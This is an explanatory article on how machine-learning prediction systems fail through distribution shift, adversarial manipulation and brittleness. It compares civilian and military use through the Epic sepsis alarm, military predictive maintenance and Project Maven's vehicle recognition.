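# Shared risks of machine-learning prediction systems in military and civilian use

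## How prediction systems fail, and what differs between military and civilian use

A prediction system is software that learns from past examples to estimate something unknown, such as what an image shows, whether a patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or whether a machine part will break. In the statistical sense used here, "prediction" covers any estimate of missing information as well as forecasts, so software that labels a photograph predicts the label. Hospitals, courts, carmakers and banks use such systems. Armed forces use them to sort intelligence, identify targets and schedule maintenance, often with techniques that companies first developed for commercial use.

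Prediction systems fail in similar ways in military and civilian use. Conditions change after training, opponents tamper with the data, and accuracy sometimes drops sharply in situations that the training examples did not cover. How often these failures happen and how much harm they cause depend on the task.

### Learning from labelled examples

Developers start with examples that each pair an input, x, with the correct answer, y, called the label. In fraud detection, x might be the details of a card payment and y the bank's later finding on whether it was fraudulent. The system is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the function's outputs are from the labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that training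 minimises the average loss over the available examples, while the user wants a low average loss over the whole population from which the examples came. Developers rely on the examples because they do not have data for the whole population.

Developers set aside some labelled examples before training a system and measure its accuracy on them afterwards. Ideally, these test examples come from the same source as the training examples. The usual method, described in the University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *Distribution Shift* (2024), is to shuffle the full dataset and split it. A score of 95% on such a test is good evidence of 95% accuracy on more data of the same kind, but weak evidence of accuracy at another hospital, with another camera or in another year. Checking that requires external validation, which means testing the system on data from places or times not used to build it, preferably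 by people other than its maker.

The textbook gives a firsthand account of a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without learning anything about the disease. It would also have scored well on a randomly held-out portion of those samples. The same chapter describes a US Army classifier that seemed to detect tanks in aerial photographs of a forest but had learned to distinguish morning shadows from noon light. The chapter gives no source for this story, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

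### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. Three quantities help distinguish its forms: P(x), the frequency of different inputs; P(y), the frequency of different answers; and P(y|x), the probability of an answer given a particular input. For a yes-or-no question, P(y) gives the base rate, which is the share of cases where the answer is yes.

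A change in P(x) occurs when a system that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the relation between picture and answer holds, but the training data contained nothing like the new pictures. A change in P(y) occurs when influenza becomes common in winter. The disease produces the same symptoms as in July, but a person with a cough and a fever is more likely to have it. P(y|x) therefore changes too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes in its comparison of shift types.

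Concept drift is a change over time in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, that a change in the base rate does not fully explain. In credit scoring, a common cause is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). An applicant with the same income, job and debts may then have a different risk of default than when the bank collected its data.

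Engineers can sometimes correct for a change in inputs without new labels. They weight each training example by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the probability of that input in the training data and p(x) is its probability in use, and then retrain the model. The method fails for inputs that never occurred in training, because q(x) is zero for them.

A similar method can correct for a change in the base rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in tests, and flags 26% of all patients in a new clinic. If p is the clinic's base rate, meaning the share of its patients who are sick, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, and p is 0.2. This estimate requires no confirmed diagnoses from the clinic, but it assumes that the disease looks the same there as it did in the tests, so that the 90% and 10% rates still hold.

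Concept drift is a change in the correct answers for the same inputs. The textbook describes an extreme case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa while the pictures stay the same, so software that monitors only the pictures would detect no change. Someone has to obtain ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the system, and then update or retrain the system.

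Errors in a prediction system can be slow to come to light, as with Google's influenza model. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Google researchers found in 2008 that search queries tracked the spread of influenza. The model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it overpredicted influenza by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. Google released few details, so the cause remains uncertain, but CSET attributes the errors to changes in people's search behaviour, partly caused by Google's changes to its own product.

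Using a system can also change the data it relies on. In an invented example from the textbook, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in trainers and starts lending on that basis. Applicants find out and buy Oxfords, so shoes no longer predict repayment.

### Adversarial manipulation

Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make a system err. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, separates such intentional failures from those that arise without an attacker. Evasion changes the input to a finished system. In one of the taxonomy's examples, researchers added noise to an X-ray image and moved the output from normal to abnormal. Poisoning changes the data a system learns from. Researchers added malicious records to a dataset on warfarin, a blood thinner. When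 these records made up 8% of the dataset, the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. Both were research demonstrations and harmed nobody. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's taxonomy of attacks, compiled for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also uses evasion and poisoning as standard terms.

The two attacks call for different defences. An evader needs access only to the input when the system is used, but must repeat the attack for each new case. A poisoner must act earlier but may affect every later prediction, and retraining the system on the same contaminated data will not remove the fault. Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that neither attack requires breaking into a system. The attacker can submit an image or a record as a legitimate user would, so passwords and access controls offer little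 protection.

The usual remedy for concept drift is to keep training on fresh data, but attackers can poison that data. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay learned partly from its conversations with users, and hostile users corrupted what it later wrote.

### Brittleness

Every prediction system makes ordinary errors. If a system is right 95% of the time on data like its test data, its operators can expect about one error in 20 cases and can hire reviewers or set money aside to deal with them. Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy after a small or unusual change in conditions, often without the system warning its operators. Many errors then occur close together, and the confidence the system reports may stay as high as before.

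Siva Kumar and colleagues list tilted, zoomed and noisy images among the ordinary disturbances that can cause failure. The textbook mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups because no training image had a face that filled the frame. It also describes a roadside detector for driverless cars that was trained partly on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector learned that texture, so it was useless in a real car.

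Brittleness and distribution shift overlap because both involve a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x). Distribution shift is the change itself, and brittleness is how steeply accuracy falls in response. In the same fog, one driverless car may lose a little accuracy while another loses most of it. Brittleness also helps attackers who try to evade a system, because they look for small changes that produce large errors.

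### From an estimate to a decision

Anyone deciding whether to act on a system's output needs to know its precision and calibration as well as its accuracy. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct. If a bank's software flags 50 payments and 40 are fraudulent, its precision is 80%. Precision depends partly on the base rate, so a larger share of the same software's alarms will be false where fraud is rarer. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system makes predictions with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right.

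Calibration matters because it allows a simple rule for decisions. Let p be the estimated probability that the thing is present, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because action is a mistake only when the thing is absent. Holding back carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when p exceeds

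C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for the rule, which in this form assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. An example from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, applies the rule to bank loans, where accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. The threshold for treating an applicant as bad is then 1/6, or about 17%. The notes to the example give 1/5, but that is the ratio of the costs. According to the notes, the model must also be calibrated and the data representative.

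In a hypothetical case, a company runs software that disconnects computers from its network when they seem to carry a virus. Disconnecting a clean machine costs $4,000 in lost work, while leaving an infected one connected until the nightly scan costs $1,000. A false alarm thus costs four times as much as a miss, so the software should disconnect a computer only when the probability of infection is above a threshold of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

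The software gives each of 100 machines a 0.85 probability of carrying the virus. If it is well calibrated, 85 carry the virus and 15 are clean. Disconnecting all 100 costs 15 × $4,000, or $60,000, and leaving them connected costs 85 × $1,000, or $85,000. Following the rule means disconnecting them, which saves $25,000.

Suppose that calibration has failed and only 60 of the 100 machines carry the virus. The software still outputs 0.85, and the rule still recommends disconnection. Disconnecting them costs 40 × $4,000, or $160,000, against $60,000 for doing nothing. A fall in the base rate from 50% to about 21%, with everything else unchanged, would produce this error. Too little confidence also costs money. If the software outputs 0.7 for a group in which 90 of 100 machines carry the virus, the company leaves them connected and loses $90,000 when it could have lost $40,000. In both cases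 the arithmetic is correct, and only a later check of the machines could reveal the mistake.

If a miss is instead four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.2. The same software, with the same accuracy, would then justify very different actions.

### Data, adversaries and stakes

Military and civilian tasks tend to differ in their data, their adversaries and their stakes.

Military and civilian prediction systems differ in how much data they have, how fresh it is and whether their users ever learn the true outcome. A bank processes a great many payments and learns within weeks which ones customers dispute, but it never finds out whether the loan applicants it refused would have repaid. Armies usually know much less. After an air strike, for example, nobody may be able to establish who was in the building. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* notes that commanders struggle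 to get accurate data even on their own forces, and that the availability of sensors skews the data they have. It adds that questions such as what the enemy will do involve uncertainty that no dataset removes.

The threat from adversaries depends on who gains from an error and what they can do to cause one. A spammer gains a few clicks and can test messages against a filter repeatedly, but risks prosecution. A hostile state, which no court will stop, can build decoys, steal software or prepare for years.

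The stakes depend on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many decisions the system makes. A bad translation on a website is one of millions the system produces, and the reader can try again. A strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, and a commander may face that choice only once.

In an article from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, CSET offered policymakers the rule of thumb that machine learning will struggle most where people have an incentive to subvert it. Its military examples are cyberdefence, intelligence collection and any battlefield use, and its civilian examples are fraud, human trafficking and poaching. CSET adds that users should consider how quickly they can recover from a failure, since poachers who evade a system for a time may still be caught, while even a temporary failure in combat can be catastrophic.

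The second rule is that prediction systems can fail when the relationships they rely on suddenly break. Systems often use proxies, as when a retailer's software infers pregnancy from large purchases of unscented lotion, and they seldom detect that a proxy has stopped working. This problem was harder for models of COVID-19 deaths, because each new policy changed both how many people fell ill and how many got tested. The remaining rule is that conditions are favourable when fresh data arrive continuously and no single decision carries high stakes, as in speech recognition, translation and web search. The rules rest on a handful of examples and give no measured failure rates, but they focus on the features of a task rather than the kind of organisation that performs it.

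### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) explain in economic terms why commercial success may not carry over to war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and use "judgment" to mean deciding how much each outcome matters. In the threshold rule, prediction supplies p and judgment supplies C_FP and C_FN.

When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. Cheaper bread expands the market for butter. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, so good data and clear judgment should become more valuable. War provides less of both than commerce does, since combat information is unreliable and people disagree about what a military error costs. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks accordingly:

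| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A targeting system may fire on civilians or friendly troops if it has a precise instruction but too little data to carry it out.

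Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if software becomes good at solving a problem, a capable enemy will try to change the problem by adopting tactics or aims that the training data did not include. Distribution shift in war is therefore often deliberate. Their longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. Later work has largely agreed. Brenner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that secrecy rules, corrupted data and enemy deception often leave too little data to prevent strategic surprise, although he expects short-term forecasts to improve. The foreword to US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) also rejects the idea that faster computation can replace military judgment.

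In a theoretical paper on decision-making, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment complement each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult. Better predictions may therefore add little where commanders cannot say what they value.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, tests the argument against eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, consider favourable to machine learning. The conditions are:

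- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large digital datasets
- clear goals and feedback
- no long chains of reasoning from common sense
- no need for a detailed explanation
- some tolerance for error
- slow change in the thing to be learned
- no special physical skill

Lindsay finds that war complicates all eight conditions. Exercises can generate training data for some tactical situations, but real combat brings surprises. Commanders also have to justify their decisions, sometimes before a court martial. If AI speeds up war, as many expect, the condition of slow change will be harder to meet. Armies routinely accept mistakes, so the condition of tolerance for error seems easier to meet, but a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation allows far fewer mistakes.

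This argument rests on economic theory and military history. None of these works measures the same system in both a civilian and a military setting, and the contrast between commerce and war is too broad for many individual tasks. Payroll, recruitment, medical care and supply are much the same in an army as in a large company. Civilian organisations also face card fraudsters and malware writers who study their defences and adapt, so, judged by adversaries alone, a bank's fraud team has a harder task than an army's payroll office.

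Lindsay largely accepts this, and says that "military AI" may not make sense as a single category. He argues that a task's potential for automation depends on how institutionalised it is, meaning how far stable rules, standards and shared procedures govern it. He expects AI to be most useful to militaries in the parts of war that most resemble peace.

Military logistics still differs from retail logistics because an enemy has an incentive to attack supply lines, while few people would attack a retailer's warehouse. A depot's peacetime records describe peacetime consumption, so a routine military task with excellent data may lose that advantage when fighting begins, which is also when its errors do more harm.

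## A hospital sepsis alarm and military forecasts of equipment failure

Hospitals use prediction systems to warn of sepsis, and armed forces use them to forecast which aircraft or vehicle parts will fail. The systems' errors come from causes such as a change in the mix of patients or a poor definition of the right answer, rather than from deliberate deception. Staff usually learn later whether the patient developed sepsis or the part failed.

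### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell when a patient is developing it. The model uses information already in the patient's record: demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. It produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

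The original version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 1 gives 73%. "Penalised" means that large weights count against the model during training, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so most hospitals that bought the model had contributed no training data.

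### The validation in Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or about 7%.

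The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model reached 0.63 in Michigan. Its calibration was also poor.

The researchers then counted the alerts that a threshold of 6 would produce, a value within Epic's recommended range. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. The other counts follow by subtraction:

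| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Precision was 843/6,971, or about 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. An alert was still somewhat informative, since 12% of patients with one had sepsis, compared with 5% of those without.

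A precision of 12% may be high enough for a medical alarm. Under the cost rule from the previous section, responding to such alerts is worthwhile on average if missing a case does more than about seven times as much harm as checking a healthy patient. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, so the harm may well be that much greater. However, the rule assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, while nurses who receive thousands of them may start to ignore the real ones. Doctors had also begun treating many of the patients before the model identified them. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 alerts overall.

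### Why the developer's figures were higher

Different patients explain only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, gave Malcom two other reasons in the Michigan Medicine article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic thus trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

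The original model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion, when a warning is least useful. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and discarded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently. The fall in AUC therefore reflects both distribution shift and a change in what was measured, and the study does not separate the two.

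Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

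Epic is right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alert. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but more missed cases of sepsis. It would not change the AUC of 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

Results from other hospitals are better evidence of distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

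*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results varied so much between sites that this average is a poor guide to any single hospital. Epic told Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it locally.

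### Alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 changed the patient population within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared one week from before each system's first COVID-19 case with one week from about three weeks after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

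Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the loss of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition of those already there.

The increase shows a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. The base rate of sepsis may also have risen, and the relation between symptoms and sepsis may have changed, because COVID-19 can produce some of the signs of sepsis. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether either of these changes happened or whether more of the alerts were false. The researchers point out that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial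 infections.

A hospital can count alerts immediately, without needing diagnoses to compare them with. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also adjust the model's parameters by retraining it on their own past records, which Epic calls localisation. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

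Andrew Wong, who led the critical study of 2021, also led the main test of the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new model generated the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. For each health system, they chose the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

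| Health system | Sepsis rate in the analysis | AUC | Threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its precision from 7% to 14%. The thresholds still varied widely between sites. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases, even though both sites had retrained the model locally.

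The study cannot show how much local retraining helped, because every site did it before switching the model on. Epic had also changed the algorithm and dealt with earlier criticisms of the method at the same time. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to run the new model with and without local retraining on the same patients.

The researchers counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis.

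Measured performance also depends on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint on the new version at Tufts, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every score counts separately, with precision falling from 14.5% to 4%. The per-patient figures show whether the model eventually flags the right people, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert now needs something closer to the per-score figures.

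### Forecasting equipment failure

Military mechanics traditionally repair equipment after it breaks or replace parts on a fixed schedule, such as a tyre every 30,000 miles. Predictive maintenance aims to replace a part shortly before it would fail. Sensors record signs of wear, such as heat or vibration. Software compares these readings with past records and prompts mechanics to act. Some of this software uses machine learning and some uses simpler rules.

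The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the armed services had made limited progress. They had fitted sensors to many aircraft and started trials on ships and vehicles, but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

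The services did report successes. Sensors on an Apache attack helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Army credited predictive maintenance with preventing four serious accidents, and the Navy estimated that it had avoided 29 emergency landings by replacing faulty helicopter parts early. These examples show that some warnings were useful, but they do not show how many were false or how many failures came without warning. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the historical data to prove that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

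Failures of important parts are rare, partly because mechanics replace them early. A gearbox removed on schedule leaves no record of when it would have failed. The Navy chose its Arleigh Burke destroyers for a trial because they had more reliable historical data than other ships. When failures are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose one gearbox in 1,000 is about to fail, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 gearboxes, it would flag 90 that are about to fail and 999 that are sound, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

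A change of mission can make old records misleading. If a helicopter squadron moves from a temperate base to a desert, its engines take in more sand and run hotter. Sensors can detect the higher temperatures, which are a change in P(x). But if no sensor measures sand, engines may fail sooner than before at the same readings, which is a change in P(y|x). Systems that detect vehicles in aerial images face a related problem in new terrain. Age has a similar effect, and GAO notes that the services have kept weapon systems in use beyond their expected lives while operational demands have grown.

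Data from different vehicles and ships are also hard to combine. Army units did not have enough portable computers to download sensor data, and some aircraft used obsolete memory cards. The Navy had increased the frequency of some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, but ships had limited bandwidth for sending data ashore. If records stay on separate ships or in separate databases, data from a failure on one vehicle or ship cannot improve the forecast for another.

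Mechanics, like nurses, may stop acting on prompts they do not trust. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew ignored the prompts, partly because the algorithms were wrong. The crew responded more often in a second trial, after engineers had corrected the algorithms and trainers had explained the system, but it is unclear which change mattered more.

Prediction seems easier in civil aviation because airlines fly large fleets on regular routes. One airline told GAO that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts were valid, and another company estimated that predictive maintenance had cut its operational disruptions by 30% to 50%. If "valid" means that mechanics found a real fault, the first figure implies far higher precision than the sepsis model's. But both numbers are the companies' own claims, and the 95% does not measure how many failures the software missed, so the figures do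 not support a direct comparison with military forecasts.

### Learning from later outcomes

A hospital can store each score and compare it with the patient's final diagnosis after discharge. A maintenance unit can similarly inspect the parts it removes and record those that break without warning. These comparisons give precision and the share of cases missed, and repeating them every few months can reveal a decline. Some other systems, such as those that score people as likely militants, may never be checked this way.

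Acting on a warning makes the outcome harder to interpret. If a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Maintenance warnings are easier to check because mechanics can take a replaced gearbox apart and look for cracks.

A system's performance is also harder to measure when there are few outcomes to check. Michigan had 2,552 sepsis cases, enough to estimate the model's true detection rate at between about 31% and 35%. If a forecasting system caught three of five gearbox failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%. A military may need years of records, or data pooled from several fleets, to notice a decline that a large hospital could detect in months.

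Hospitals often install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, as Wong and colleagues note in the 2026 study. Epic says that models need local analysis and tuning, and its *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* describes a tool that lets hospitals measure how well the sepsis model identifies sepsis in their own patients.

The armed services have been slower to set up such checks. By January 2026, they had carried out nine of the 16 recommendations in the 2022 report, according to GAO's follow-up. Each service had put an office in charge of predictive maintenance, but only the Navy had met the recommendations on both measuring and monitoring results. Its measures include maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. These can show whether maintenance is improving, but to find errors in the forecasts, the services also need a record of each prompt and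 what mechanics found when they inspected the part.

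## Finding military vehicles in aerial and satellite images

Armies use image recognition to search drone video and satellite pictures for tanks, trucks and missile launchers. Often nobody can inspect a vehicle in enemy territory to confirm what it was, whereas a mechanic can open a gearbox that software has flagged. The best-known system belongs to Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017. Evidence on its accuracy is sparse and mostly second-hand. An Air Force experiment and a public benchmark of satellite images show more clearly how accuracy falls when the camera or the scenery changes.

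### Project Maven's image recognition

US drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. One estimate for 2011 was 327,000 hours, cited in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Richard Shultz, a professor of international politics, and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. By 2017, US forces in the Middle East may have collected about 700,000 hours a year. Maven's software was meant to search this video and point analysts to the parts worth watching. It locates and categorizes vehicles, people, buildings and weapons in each picture. In 2020 the project began training models on satellite photographs as well.

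The name Maven also covers a later product. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven's target recognition from the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that combines the detections from that recognition with many other kinds of data and now includes language models. The accuracy figures below are for the image recognition.

The training images came from the military's archives, which were split across databases that engineers could not search together. Shultz and Clarke describe how the team bought large hard drives, mailed them to units in the field and asked for their richest data. The drives came back to Tampa, Florida, where reviewers chose suitable footage and labellers marked the objects in it. At any time, 50 or more drives were in transit. By December 2017, workers had labelled 150,000 images by hand, and by 2024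 the collection held at least four million images of military objects.

The software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite pictures or live drone video, and blue boxes around friendly forces and places that troops must not strike. An analyst then confirms or rejects each label. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, quotes an officer describing how they agreed with the detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that speed, a human check may catch few errors.

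A correct label can also contribute to a wrong decision. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software apparently identified the vehicle correctly, but the label "vehicle" does not indicate who is inside.

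### Accuracy in the field

The early versions performed poorly. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that some mistook clouds for flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan a year later. Shultz and Clarke put the accuracy of the first detections at about 50%. Special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it.

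Maven could still find things that people overlooked. In one test, the team ran it on video from a planned drone strike in which a shepherd had walked into the target area. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, and the software detected him in less than one. This single case was chosen because the software did well, so it does not contradict the poor average performance.

The most widely quoted figures come from Manson's article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in February 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that did most to develop Maven's use in targeting, correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% or less in snow. Most later accounts repeat these figures without adding to them. York (2024), for example, gives them in the Kyiv Independent and mentions only that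 they involved various types of imaging data.

The test does not appear to be public, so outsiders do not know when it took place, how many images it included, which version of the software it used, or whether the soldiers and the system examined the same images for the same length of time. The snow figure might be based on hundreds of images or on a few dozen.

It is also unclear what "60%" measures. It could be the share of real tanks that the system found, the share of its "tank" labels that were correct (its precision), or its score at identifying the type of vehicle in pictures that each showed only one. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Suppose 100 tanks are spread over 50 square kilometres and a system with that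 error rate finds 60 of them. It would also produce 500 false detections, so only 60 of its 560 detections, or about 11%, would be correct.

A system that is less accurate than people can still help them. If both figures measure the share of tanks found, analysts miss 16% of tanks and the software misses 40%. If they also make their mistakes independently, both would miss the same tank about 6% of the time (0.16 × 0.40). Their mistakes are probably not independent, because a tank half buried in snow is hard for both to spot. Analysts who rely on the yellow boxes to decide where to look would also lose some of this benefit.

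### Official figures since 2024

Newer official statements mostly concern speed and volume. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the delay in producing detections had improved by 80% in a year. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that he also said analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery with the software's help. He told a conference covered by Breaking Defense (2025) that, in one exercise, a unit had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes.

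In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a description of its own work, NGA credits Maven with "high accuracy". The agency does not appear to have published an error rate to support this, and no newer official figures seem to have replaced those from 2024. Shabibi likewise found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. This lack of evidence does not show that Maven has failed, because officials have for years exempted the project from freedom of information requests, as Kraus notes.

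NGA has a process that could produce such figures. In August 2024, it launched a pilot programme to assess how robust and reliable image-recognition models are (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The agency has since written formal criteria and accredited two models, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Accreditation shows that a model met a standard, but people outside the agency can't tell how well it would work in snow without the scores and test conditions.

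### New terrain

Manson's *Point, click, destroy* provides the best evidence that Maven's errors depend on where it operates. It reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

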